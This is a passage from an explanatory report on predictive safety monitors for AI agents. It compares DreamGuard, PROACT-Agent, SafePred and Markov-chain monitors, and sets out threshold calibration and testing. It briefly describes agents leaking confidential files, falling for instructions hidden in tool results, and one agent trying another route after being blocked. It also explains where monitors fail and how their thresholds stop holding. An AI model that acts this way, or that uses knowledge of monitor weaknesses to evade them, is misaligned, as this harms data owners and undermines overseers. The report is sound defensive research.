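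*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes routinely running such a test when fitting the chain. One check compares a chain that predicts from the current state alone with one that also uses the previous state, and penalises the second for its extra parameters. Another compares the predicted number of steps to success with the number in the recorded runs. If either check fails, the builder should divide the runs into more similar groups before counting transitions. SafetyDrift's separate matrices for each category are an example.

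Adding more facts to the state makes risk harder to estimate, because each state then appears in fewer runs. With 200 runs, a company can estimate the risk from two states fairly well. If it added ten yes-or-no questions, there could be up to 1,024 times as many states, and most of them might never appear in the records. Smoothing would still produce a number for each of them, but that number would come mainly from the smoothing. SafetyDrift's accuracy at predicting the next state levelled off after about 200 traces for a chain with five levels, but Dhodapkar and Pishori expect the full set of 60 states to need more.

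In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid writing the states by hand. Their method creates one state for each kind of action, so the current state is the kind of action the agent took last. Across twelve public datasets, this gave between 7 and 43 states, few enough for each one to appear often. They used statistics from these states to predict which runs would fail. The best AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen failed run received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

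These results concern task failure, not safety violations. States based only on the last action may also predict leaks poorly, because an agent that has just written a file would be in the same state whether or not it had read confidential data. Cho and colleagues tried grouping actions by how well they predicted the outcome on eight labelled datasets, and this raised the AUROC by an average of 0.044. This suggests that choosing states with the outcome in mind helps.

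In the same work, a single chain built from the runs of four language models on a customer-service benchmark contained every move that each model made. The tools and tasks therefore seem to determine which moves are possible more than the model does. But the models may make those moves with different probabilities, and the estimated risk depends on those probabilities. A company that replaces its model could probably keep the states but would have to count the moves again.

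Markov chains may still have an advantage over predictors that map observations directly to a risk score, as many neural networks do. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that its Markov monitors were more accurate and more cautious than such model-free methods. A chain is also easier to inspect. If the customer-feedback agent's monitor raises an alarm, the company can see which state caused it and how many recorded runs the estimate is based on.

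## Predicting risk with trained neural models

The accuracy of a Markov monitor depends on the states its designers chose. A neural network can instead learn from recorded runs which details matter. This removes the need to define states by hand, but the learned states are hard to interpret. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example of such a monitor.

### How DreamGuard scores an action

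DreamGuard checks each action the agent proposes before the harness carries it out. Suppose the customer-feedback agent has read a confidential file and now proposes an email to an outside address. A language model with fixed weights turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed email into embeddings of 2,560 numbers each. A small recurrent network combines these with its memory of the run so far. The memory has a fixed size (1,024 numbers, plus 32 variables that each take one of 32 values), so the monitor doesn't need to reprocess the whole run at every step.

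The network then predicts what its memory would contain after the email. This makes it a world model, a model that predicts how actions change the environment. It predicts only the part of its memory that the email server's reply would determine, not the text of the reply. Two other networks score this predicted state. One estimates the immediate hazard, which is how likely this action itself is to cause harm. The other estimates whether the run is building up to a hazard, which the paper calls prefix risk.

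Training has two stages. The network first learns from recorded runs to predict the embedding of each next observation. It then learns the two scores from runs whose first hazardous step is known. Removing the first stage raised the false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 9.8% to 92.0%.

### A label that fades with distance

DreamGuard looks only one step ahead when it predicts its next state. Its longer view comes from the label that trains the prefix-risk score. For a step that comes d steps before the first hazard, the label is

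y = exp(−(d − 1)/ρ) if d is between 1 and K, and 0 if d is larger than K.

The decay ρ sets how quickly the label fades, and K is the furthest distance that counts as a warning. Lin and colleagues chose ρ = 1.5 and K = 3. The hazardous step itself has a label of 1, and every step of a safe run has a label of 0.

| Steps before the hazard | Label with K = 3 | Label without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
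| 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 |

Training pushes the score towards the average label of similar prefixes, so the score is not the probability of a violation. If half the runs that look a certain way reach a hazard three steps later (label 0.26) and the other half stay safe (label 0), the ideal score is 0.13, although the chance of a hazard is 50%. A company can use the score to rank runs by risk, but it can't read the score as a probability, as it could the output of a Markov chain.

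### Combining the scores

A single prefix-risk score is noisy, so DreamGuard keeps two averages of it. One covers all past steps and gives more weight to recent ones. The other is a plain average over the last few steps. DreamGuard combines both with the immediate-hazard score through a rule called noisy-or, whose standard form is

S = 1 − (1 − w₁ × hazard)(1 − w₂ × long average)(1 − w₃ × short average).

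The weights w control how much each signal counts. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then a hazard score of 0.2 and two averages of 0.4 give S = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.49. Several weak signals can therefore together trigger an alarm, and one strong signal is enough by itself.

DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold. Otherwise, if S reaches a second threshold, it holds the action and interrupts the run for a cautious response, such as asking a person. If neither score reaches its threshold, the action passes. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the scores of safe runs, using conformal calibration.

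### Results on four benchmarks

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard only on the SafetyDrift runs of simulated office work. They then applied it with the same thresholds to three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate hazards. AgentDojo contains malicious instructions hidden in tool results, Agent Security Bench covers direct and indirect attacks on agents, and ASSE-Security includes data leaks and misused credentials.

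| Benchmark | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.964 | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.749 | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.821 | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.829 | 16 ms |

Each check took an average of 25 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor. Compared with six other monitors, DreamGuard had the highest F1 on every benchmark except AgentDojo. There, AgentDoG-1.5, a model trained to judge agents' trajectories, scored 0.800. Llama Guard 4, Meta's general filter for harmful content, scored 0.783 and flagged only 6.3% of safe runs.

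DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs but only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs, partly because many of the ASSE-Security hazards occur with little warning.

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard live as a monitor for an agent built on GPT-5.1. The test covered 100 ASSE-Security cases, with simulated tools and at most six steps per case.

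| Monitor | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Benign tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard's safety rate was 72.92%, and its utility rate, the share of benign tasks completed, was 90.38%. Its lead over TS-Guard, a trained model that checks each tool call, was three cases. With DreamGuard, the agent completed two fewer benign tasks than with no monitor. That drop is surprisingly small, given that the setting for this test allowed alarms on up to 60% of safe calibration runs. The threshold behaves differently on new kinds of run.

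### How much the 96.3% shows

The test was small. The published rates are consistent with the monitor detecting 26 of 27 unsafe runs and raising one false alarm on 27 safe runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 99% for the detection rate. The early-warning rates for most of the other monitors are instead consistent with 31 unsafe runs (87.1% is 27 of 31), so the early-warning comparison may not use the same runs for every monitor.

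The runs were also short for a test of "long-horizon" risk. Dhodapkar and Pishori, who recorded them, report lengths of 2 to 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3. A coding agent's run of hundreds of steps would be a much harder test of whether a fixed-size memory retains the relevant information.

A more serious problem is that the type of task alone predicts nearly every violation in these runs, as the category rule in the previous section showed. DreamGuard takes the task instruction as input, so it could have learned the same rule. Its warnings came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard, but its training labels are zero for any step more than three steps before a hazard. Some alarms must therefore have come at steps where training should have pushed both scores towards zero. Such early alarms would be unsurprising if the network were responding to the type of task. But one false alarm in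 27 is probably better than the category rule would achieve, so DreamGuard may have learned something more.

The paper's example of accumulating risk is not very convincing. An agent had to replace a vulnerable software package. Over its first seven actions, the combined score rose to 0.34 and then fell to 0.007. It jumped to 0.92 on the eighth, which DreamGuard held. That action was the hazardous step, so the example shows no early warning or visible build-up. The supposed hazard was a request to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which seems an ordinary step when updating a package.

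### PROACT-Agent: building the training data

*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the training data. Its monitor is an ordinary seven-billion-parameter language model trained to read a prefix and output "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason.

The data come from finished runs in four published datasets, with each run cut into prefixes. A run of four steps gives five prefixes, because the user's request alone counts as one. If the run first becomes unsafe at step 3, the prefixes with zero, one and two steps are safe and the prefix with three steps is unsafe. The pipeline discards the four-step prefix, because an agent stopped at step 3 would never reach it.

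Language models do nearly all the labelling. One proposes where each run becomes unsafe and writes plausible reasoning for steps that lack it. Four models then vote on each prefix, and another settles disagreements. Finally, a model adapts the English examples for China, for instance by replacing Instagram with RedNote. This process produces 155,780 labelled prefixes.

These labels mark when the agent should stop, but don't give the probability of a violation in the next few steps, so PROACT-Agent is closer to a detector than a predictor. It runs after a tool returns its result and before the agent's model reads it. This is a good point to catch a malicious instruction in a web page, but too late to stop an email that the tool has already sent.

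Jia and colleagues tested the monitor on unfamiliar data by training it on two of the four datasets, AgentAlign and ToolSafety, and testing it on the other two, R-Judge and ATBench. This is stricter than a random split, which can put near-copies of a run in both the training and test sets. F1 on unsafe prefixes was 91.46%, compared with 96.34% when the monitor was trained on runs from all four datasets and tested on new runs from the same datasets. In 90.63% of the unsafe runs from the held-out datasets, the monitor flagged the first unsafe prefix and none of the earlier ones.

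Two existing monitors, Qwen3Guard and TS-Guard, had F1 scores of about 72% on the same test. Jia and colleagues did not retrain them on the new data, so part of the gap may come from different definitions of "unsafe". The same models labelled the training and test runs, so PROACT-Agent was tested on new runs using the labelling standards it was trained on.

The AgentDojo result doesn't have this weakness, because AgentDojo uses its own checks to determine whether an attack succeeded. In 10,439 attacked cases, PROACT-Agent reduced the number of successful attacks from 2,173 (20.82%) to 42 (0.40%). It also stopped 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack (7.2%). Every alarm ends the run, so the user's legitimate task stops along with the attack. PROACT-Agent typically took about half a second per check, and more than a second when the prefix was over 6,000 tokens long.

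### Asking a language model to imagine the consequences

A general language model can also predict consequences without training on labelled runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades the computer's main copy of Python to make a project run. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that need the old version.

SafePred gives a language model the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies. The model predicts what will happen next and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It then lists the policies the action would break, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

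With SafePred, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, which tests attacks on web agents. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is much weaker. On OS-Harm's long-term-risk tasks, compliance was already 93.2% without a monitor, which is consistent with 41 of 44 tasks, so SafePred could have prevented only about three violations. A general safety prompt also achieved 100% compliance on these tasks, but the agent then completed almost no tasks.

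Lin and colleagues found SafePred much weaker on the SafetyDrift runs, where it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. They were testing a competitor outside the computer-screen setting it was designed for, so this is not a neutral comparison. SafePred's delay would be a problem in any setting, since it took 7 to 19 seconds per check across the four benchmarks, which would add about a minute to an average SafetyDrift run. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 1,500 of the larger models' predictions and report that it was about as safe as DeepSeek-V3.2, but the training examples came from OS-Harm, the benchmark they used to test it.

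*SafeMCP* (2026) also uses a language model to look ahead, but it can block the agent's access to tools as well as intervene in a particular action. If the customer-feedback agent had just opened a confidential file, such a system could remove the email tool before the agent tried to use it.

MAGE, a system that Wang, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps a separate "shadow memory" of facts relevant to safety. In principle, this memory could retain the fact that the agent has read a confidential file even after compaction removed it from the agent's own context. Lin and colleagues tested TRACES, which also tracks the state of a run, but did not test MAGE. On SafetyDrift, TRACES detected 96.3% of unsafe runs, with a false-alarm rate of 33.3% and a time of 81 milliseconds per check. On Agent Security Bench, it detected only 16.2%.

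### Whether the predictions make agents safer

An agent may become safer under a predictive monitor simply because the monitor keeps interrupting it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They used language models to predict consequences, much as SafePred does, and compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could choose to consult predictions, and agents whose actions could be blocked based on predictions.

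Blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100 on a benchmark of office-style digital work. In simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four models. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital work and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. When agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, they rarely did so in the household tasks, and safety didn't consistently improve in either setting.

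The researchers then altered what the monitor fed back to one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Feedback | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result from a test copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed predictions produced the highest safety score because the agent finished so little. Irrelevant text also produced a higher safety score than real predictions, but the agent completed moderately less work. Even running the action in a separate copy of the environment was no better than guessing. Knowing an action's immediate result may not be enough when the harm depends on later actions.

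Predictions also became less reliable for steps further ahead. Several models recognised far fewer risky steps beyond the first, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because most steps were safe.

These results don't apply directly to DreamGuard, which uses a trained network instead of written predictions. But they suggest testing any predictive monitor against one that interrupts just as often without basing its interruptions on predictions. If the agent is equally safe with both, the predictions don't improve safety.

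### Explanations and guarantees

An alarm from DreamGuard is harder to explain than one from a Markov monitor. DreamGuard can show only whether the immediate-hazard score or the combined score crossed its threshold. Its memory does not identify the earlier step that made an email dangerous, so a reviewer would have to search the trace for it.

SafePred and PROACT-Agent give plain-language reasons that are easier to use but may be wrong. SafePred at least names the policy it predicts the agent will break, which a reviewer can check. Jia and colleagues scored only PROACT-Agent's "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, so their results don't show whether its reasons are accurate.

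None of these monitors is guaranteed to catch a given share of violations. DreamGuard's calibration can limit false alarms, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. On AgentDojo, where they didn't, the false-alarm rate was 29.4%. The lack of a guarantee may be only a modest practical disadvantage compared with a Markov chain, since ProbGuard's guarantee required far more runs than its researchers had.

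### What model-made labels leave out

A monitor trained on labels from other models can be more consistent than any one of them, because their random errors partly cancel out, but it cannot learn to avoid a mistake that they all make. If all of them labelled a polite request for customer records as harmless, the monitor would learn to allow it, and a test labelled by the same models would count that as correct.

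Jia and colleagues have not carried out a systematic human study of where their runs become unsafe. People also find it difficult to identify that point. Two reviewers marked the first hazardous step in the runs that Lin and colleagues took from ASSE-Security, and they chose exactly the same step 79.6% of the time. PROACT-Agent's 90.63% therefore measures agreement with its labellers on a question that may not always have a clear answer.

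Simple rules produced most of the SafetyDrift labels and can introduce similar errors. The rules probably labelled the PyPI request a hazard because the agent had already read a sensitive file, regardless of what the request contained. DreamGuard's score improved when it learned to hold such requests.

The trace omits some facts, such as whether a contract lets the agent email customer data to the company's law firm. More data or a larger network would not reveal them. The company would have to supply the permission as an input and have people who know the rules label some of its own runs.

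## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A predictive monitor outputs a score and interrupts the agent when that score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also interrupts more safe runs. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare violations are.

### When unsafe runs are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are unsafe, and a monitor with SafetyDrift's published rates (94.7% detection and 11.8% false alarms) checks every run. It will catch about 9 of the 10 unsafe runs and flag about 1,179 of the 9,990 safe ones, so only about 0.8% of its alarms will be correct (its precision). If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 99 hours checking them all.

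With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Catching all ten violations would raise precision only from 0.80% to 0.84%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about nine of the 9,990 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is less than a hundredth of SafetyDrift's.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that each day produced a million audit records and suffered two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that flagged all twenty records would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. Burglars apparently exploited the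 same habit, preferring to defeat electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards were used to false ones.

Axelsson assumed the number of break-ins, and a company will often have to guess its own base rate too. If one run in 100 were unsafe instead of one in 1,000, the same monitor's precision would be 7.5%.

An alarm with low precision still gives some information. In the first example, it raises the probability that a run is unsafe from 0.1% to 0.8%. That could justify a quick automatic check, though probably not stopping the agent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. A company could similarly let an agent continue after a first alarm, as long as its next few steps were easy to undo.

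### False alarms per step and per run

Most monitors score every step, but one alarm is enough to interrupt a run. If each safe step has a 1% chance of raising an alarm and the steps are independent, a safe run of n steps raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a run of 200 steps, that probability is 87%. To keep it to 1%, the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.005%, or one step in 20,000.

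Steps in the same run are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if runs have n steps and the false-alarm rate per step is p, the rate per run can be anywhere from p to np (capped at 100%). It is lowest when the false alarms all fall in the same runs, and highest when they are spread across as many runs as possible.

Suppose 2% of safe runs involve an unusual task, and the monitor flags half the steps in those runs and none in any others. The false alarm rate is 1% per step, but only 2% of safe runs raise an alarm. False alarms on real agents probably cluster similarly, because a run on an unfamiliar task tends to look odd throughout. A rate of 0.005% per step would keep the rate per run to at most 1% however the alarms clustered, but it could be much stricter than necessary and make the monitor miss violations.

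Measuring the false-alarm rate per run directly is simpler. A run raises an alarm if its highest score passes the threshold, so the builder needs only the highest score from each safe run. If the agent may retry a failed task, the builder should use the highest score across all attempts. With ten independent attempts and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 40% of safe tasks would raise an alarm.

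### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses these highest scores to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It works with any scoring method and any distribution of scores.

The company first chooses the false-alarm rate α that it will accept. It then collects n safe runs that it did not use to train the monitor, and sorts their highest scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

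k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score is above the threshold. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

The next safe run will raise an alarm with probability at most α if it and the calibration runs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. In the example, the new run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 runs (99 old and one new). It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

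A low false-alarm rate requires many safe runs. For α = 0.1%, the rate that made half of the alarms real, the company needs at least 999. With fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the alarm off in that case. For DreamGuard, Lin and colleagues instead use the highest recorded score, which keeps the monitor working but weakens the guarantee. With 50 safe runs, the limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 2%, even if the company had asked for 0.1%.

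The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the company might have collected, so the threshold from one particular set can give a higher or lower false-alarm rate. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

Gao uses a stricter version that gives 95% confidence that the particular threshold chosen keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the company sets the threshold at the highest score from m independent safe runs. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m scores fell below a level that 5% of safe runs exceed, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability first drops below 5% at m = 59, so the company needs 59 safe runs. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995.

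A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robots, therefore tests each possible threshold against two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures that the monitor doesn't flag in time. If no threshold passes both tests, the method doesn't choose one.

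### When the agent or its tasks change

The guarantee no longer holds if new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that exchangeability is only approximate when a robot attempts tasks that were not in the calibration set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives the same warning about worn hardware and changed surroundings, and suggests recalibrating over time.

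The guarantee can also fail on longer runs. A 200-step run has many more chances to reach a high score than an eight-step run, so a threshold calibrated on short runs will probably flag too many long ones.

Two experiments with AI agents suggest how much the choice of tasks matters. Huang and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail its task, and calibrated it for a 10% false-alarm rate on successful runs. Every task in their test set also appeared in the other sets or in training. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the average false-alarm rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%, depending on the horizon. The excess over 10% may be mostly due to chance, because the calibration and test sets contained only 718 successful runs each.

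Gao used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs), to predict whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction in AgentDojo. The calibration and test sets had no user tasks in common. A threshold meant to give at most 10% false alarms flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate this high would have been less than 0.2%.

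DreamGuard's much higher false-alarm rate on AgentDojo fits the same pattern, and Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with runs from the new setting.

False alarms can fall mostly on one group of users even when the overall rate is acceptable. In Gao's test, a monitor that used only visible information flagged under 3% of cases with safe attempts at its stricter threshold, but 14% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. The 14% represents only two alarms, so it is weak evidence about Slack. A company should still check the rate separately for each department or type of task. If it sets separate thresholds, each would need enough safe runs of its own.

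### Choosing a threshold from costs

A limit on false alarms doesn't account for how bad a violation would be. Suppose an interruption costs the company $10 in staff time. The table compares three thresholds over 10,000 runs, 10 of them unsafe. The rates for the loose threshold come from SafetyDrift, and the other rates are invented.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Interruptions | Leaks missed | Total cost if a leak costs $1,000 | Total cost if a leak costs $20,000 |
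|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 94.7% | 11.8% | 1,188 | 0.5 | $12,400 | $22,500 |
| Medium | 70% | 1% | 107 | 3 | $4,100 | $61,100 |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 15 | 5 | $5,100 | $100,100 |
| No monitor | – | – | 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

If a leak costs $1,000, the medium threshold is the cheapest and the loose one is worse than having no monitor. If a leak costs $20,000, the loose threshold is the cheapest by a wide margin. The loose threshold becomes cheaper than the medium one when a leak costs more than about $4,400.

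These totals assume that every alarm comes early enough to prevent the leak and staff check the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. The second assumption seems optimistic given Axelsson's argument about ignored alarms, so the loose threshold is probably worse than it looks.

If the monitor outputs a true probability, the company can apply the same reasoning to each run. Letting the run continue costs pM on average, where p is the probability of a leak and M is its cost. Interrupting costs C, so the company should interrupt when p is above C/M. That threshold is 1% for the $1,000 leak and 0.05% for the $20,000 leak.

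A monitor's estimate of the probability of a violation is likely to be far too high if it was learned from test data in which violations are much more common than in ordinary use. Suppose half the runs in the test data were unsafe, and the monitor now gives a run a 90% chance of a violation. If only one run in 1,000 is unsafe in ordinary use, and safe and unsafe runs each look the same as they did in the test data, the correct probability is about 0.9%.

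Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a lower threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, which makes sense if the medical agent's mistakes do more harm. The harm from a leak may be very uncertain, so the company can try a range of plausible estimates and see whether the best threshold changes.

### Testing on new tasks and against simple rules

A monitor can score well by recognising tasks it has seen before. Dhodapkar and Pishori split their data by run rather than by task, so most of the test tasks had probably appeared in training. A stricter test keeps every run of a task on the same side of the split, including runs that differ only in names or wording. Thresholds should come from a third set of tasks, because choosing the threshold that does best on the test set inflates the result.

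Testing a monitor on new tasks isn't enough to stop it from relying on the type of task, as SafetyDrift's monitor may have done. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits AUROC into comparisons between tasks and comparisons within a task. This separates a monitor's ability to recognise difficult tasks from its ability to predict which runs of the same task will fail.

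Suppose an agent fails 90% of its runs on one task and 10% on another, with equally many runs of each. A monitor that gives every run of the first task the same high score and every run of the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 across both tasks, but 0.5 within each task, the same as guessing.

The test should also compare the monitor with simple rules, because a monitor that can't beat them adds little. One rule could flag every run in a risky category, which would have matched SafetyDrift's score. Others could flag every run that uses a network tool, every run that passes a certain number of steps, or as many runs as the monitor does, chosen at random.

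Comparing a monitor with a simpler model can show whether the added complexity helps. Huang and colleagues compared their monitor, which tracks the order of steps, with a version that had no memory of the sequence. The simpler version did slightly better on two of the four benchmarks.

The comparison should use the threshold the company intends to use, because AUROC averages over thresholds that would be useless in practice. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 at ranking individual attempts, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. In another experiment, which predicted when a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate also fell. Gao had already seen the test results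 when trying this, and a similar attempt at a stricter false-alarm limit failed, so the result shows only that AUROC can fall while performance at a chosen threshold improves.

### How certain the results are

Every published rate needs a confidence interval, especially a low false-alarm rate. SafetyDrift's test had 34 safe runs. Even if the monitor had flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 8.4% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, the monitor would raise about 840 false alarms in the 10,000-run example.

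Repeated runs of one task also provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If a test has m runs of each task and the correlation between their results is r, a total of n runs is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. With 30 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55. A simple remedy is to calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and measuring how much the result varies.

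### Counting violations the monitor never flagged

Average lead time can be misleading if it leaves out missed violations. Suppose one monitor flags five of ten unsafe runs, each eight steps early, and another flags all ten, each five steps early. The first monitor looks better if only detected violations are averaged, because its lead time is eight steps and the second's is five. But if missed violations count as zero, the first monitor's average drops to four steps, and the second is better.

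Published averages for lead time treat missed failures differently. SafetyDrift's average of 3.7 steps covers only detected violations, but counting the few it missed as zero would lower the average only to about 3.5. Huang and colleagues count every missed failure as zero, and measure lead time as a share of the run's length. Lin and colleagues define DreamGuard's average over successful early warnings only, so it should be at least one step. They report 0.61 steps on ASSE-Security, so they probably included runs without an early warning and counted each as zero.

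Tests of a monitor should report detection rate and lead time together. One of the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested looks for unusual counts of actions. It flagged every failed run on three benchmarks, but on average its first alarm came when only 4% to 8% of the run was left.

An average lead time can also hide many warnings that came too late. If a person needs five steps' notice to read the trace and respond, the most useful figure is the share of all violations that the monitor flagged at least five steps ahead.

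### Testing again after a model change

A company should repeat the calibration and the test whenever it replaces the model or makes a major change to the agent's prompt or tools, because these changes can affect both how safe runs score and how violations happen.

Dhodapkar and Pishori found some evidence that a monitor developed for one model might also work on another. They used Claude Haiku for 19 of their simulated office runs and Claude Sonnet, a larger model, for the rest. The probability of moving from the mild state to a violation was 11.6% with Haiku and 11.9% with Sonnet. However, 19 runs are too few to show that the models behave alike, and both models come from the same developer.

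To make retesting practical, the company could keep a fixed set of tasks, some designed to tempt the agent into a violation, and run the new model on all of them before release. It would use safe runs to set the new threshold and a separate group of runs to measure how many violations the monitor still catches. The company should replace some of the tasks from time to time, because a monitor repeatedly adjusted to the same test will eventually fit it too closely.

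### What an intervention hides

Alarms are much harder to check for correctness once the monitor starts interrupting the agent. If the monitor stops the customer-feedback agent after it reads a confidential file, nobody finds out whether the agent would have emailed the file outside the company. The trace looks the same whether the alarm prevented a leak or interrupted ordinary work.

Stopping runs can also spoil the data for the next version of the monitor. In the earlier Markov example, 40% of the runs in which the agent read a confidential file went on to leak data. If a monitor stopped all such runs and the company recorded them as safe, the new data would contain no leaks. A chain fitted to those data would estimate the risk as zero, and the new monitor would let these runs continue. The company should therefore record the outcome of interrupted runs as unknown.

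One solution is a shadow run, in which the monitor records its alarms but doesn't intervene, so the company can compare the alarms with what the agent actually did. Where a violation would do real harm, the agent can work with a test copy of the email system. Alternatively, the company can let the agent continue after an early alarm and have a simple rule block the email itself. This shows whether the agent would have sent the email and keeps the data inside the company, but it works only for violations that a rule can recognise at the last moment.

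Shadow runs can also reveal missed violations, but these are hard to find by chance. In the 10,000-run example, the 8,812 runs without an alarm contain, on average, about half a missed violation. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would most likely find none. Measuring the detection rate therefore requires tests with deliberately created violations, even though such tests are artificial.

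A shadow run doesn't show whether intervening would have helped, because an agent that the monitor blocks may try another route, as OpenAI's agent did when it could not get into the Medicare website. To measure the effect of intervening, the company can have the system intervene after each alarm with a probability of one half. Otherwise the run continues, with the final rule or test copy still in place to prevent harm.

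Suppose 400 runs raise an alarm, and the system intervenes in 200 of them. The results might look like this:

| After the alarm | Runs | Attempted violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 200 | 20 | 170 |
| Intervention | 200 | 4 | 140 |

In the runs without an intervention, about 10% of alarms were real. Intervening reduced attempted violations by 8 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 13) and task completion by 15 points. The company could then use its own costs to decide whether the reduction in violations was worth the lost tasks. It could also add a third group in which the system interrupts the agent at random moments, to test whether the timing of the alarms matters.

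An accurate monitor can still make an agent worse at its job. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that predicted task failures with an AUROC of 0.94. Letting it intervene lowered one agent model's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. When most runs would succeed anyway, interventions tend to disrupt more runs than they rescue. On ALFWorld, a benchmark where failure was common, intervening raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

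Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot on 50 tasks before deployment to estimate which effect will be larger. The pilot correctly anticipated the outcome on their benchmarks, but it would be far too small for rare safety violations. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 95% chance that 50 runs will contain no violation. The pilot could then measure how much work the monitor disrupts, but not how much harm it prevents.

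## What monitoring of deployed agents has shown

Several companies now monitor agents that do real work. Their reports are the best available evidence of what happens outside benchmarks, but they consist mostly of alarm counts, and the companies choose what to publish.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, the cloud data company Snowflake published a review of its detector, which scans the ordered record of an agent's session for dangerous activity. Reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged. They checked the original request, what the agent did, whether anyone had authorised it and what effect it had.

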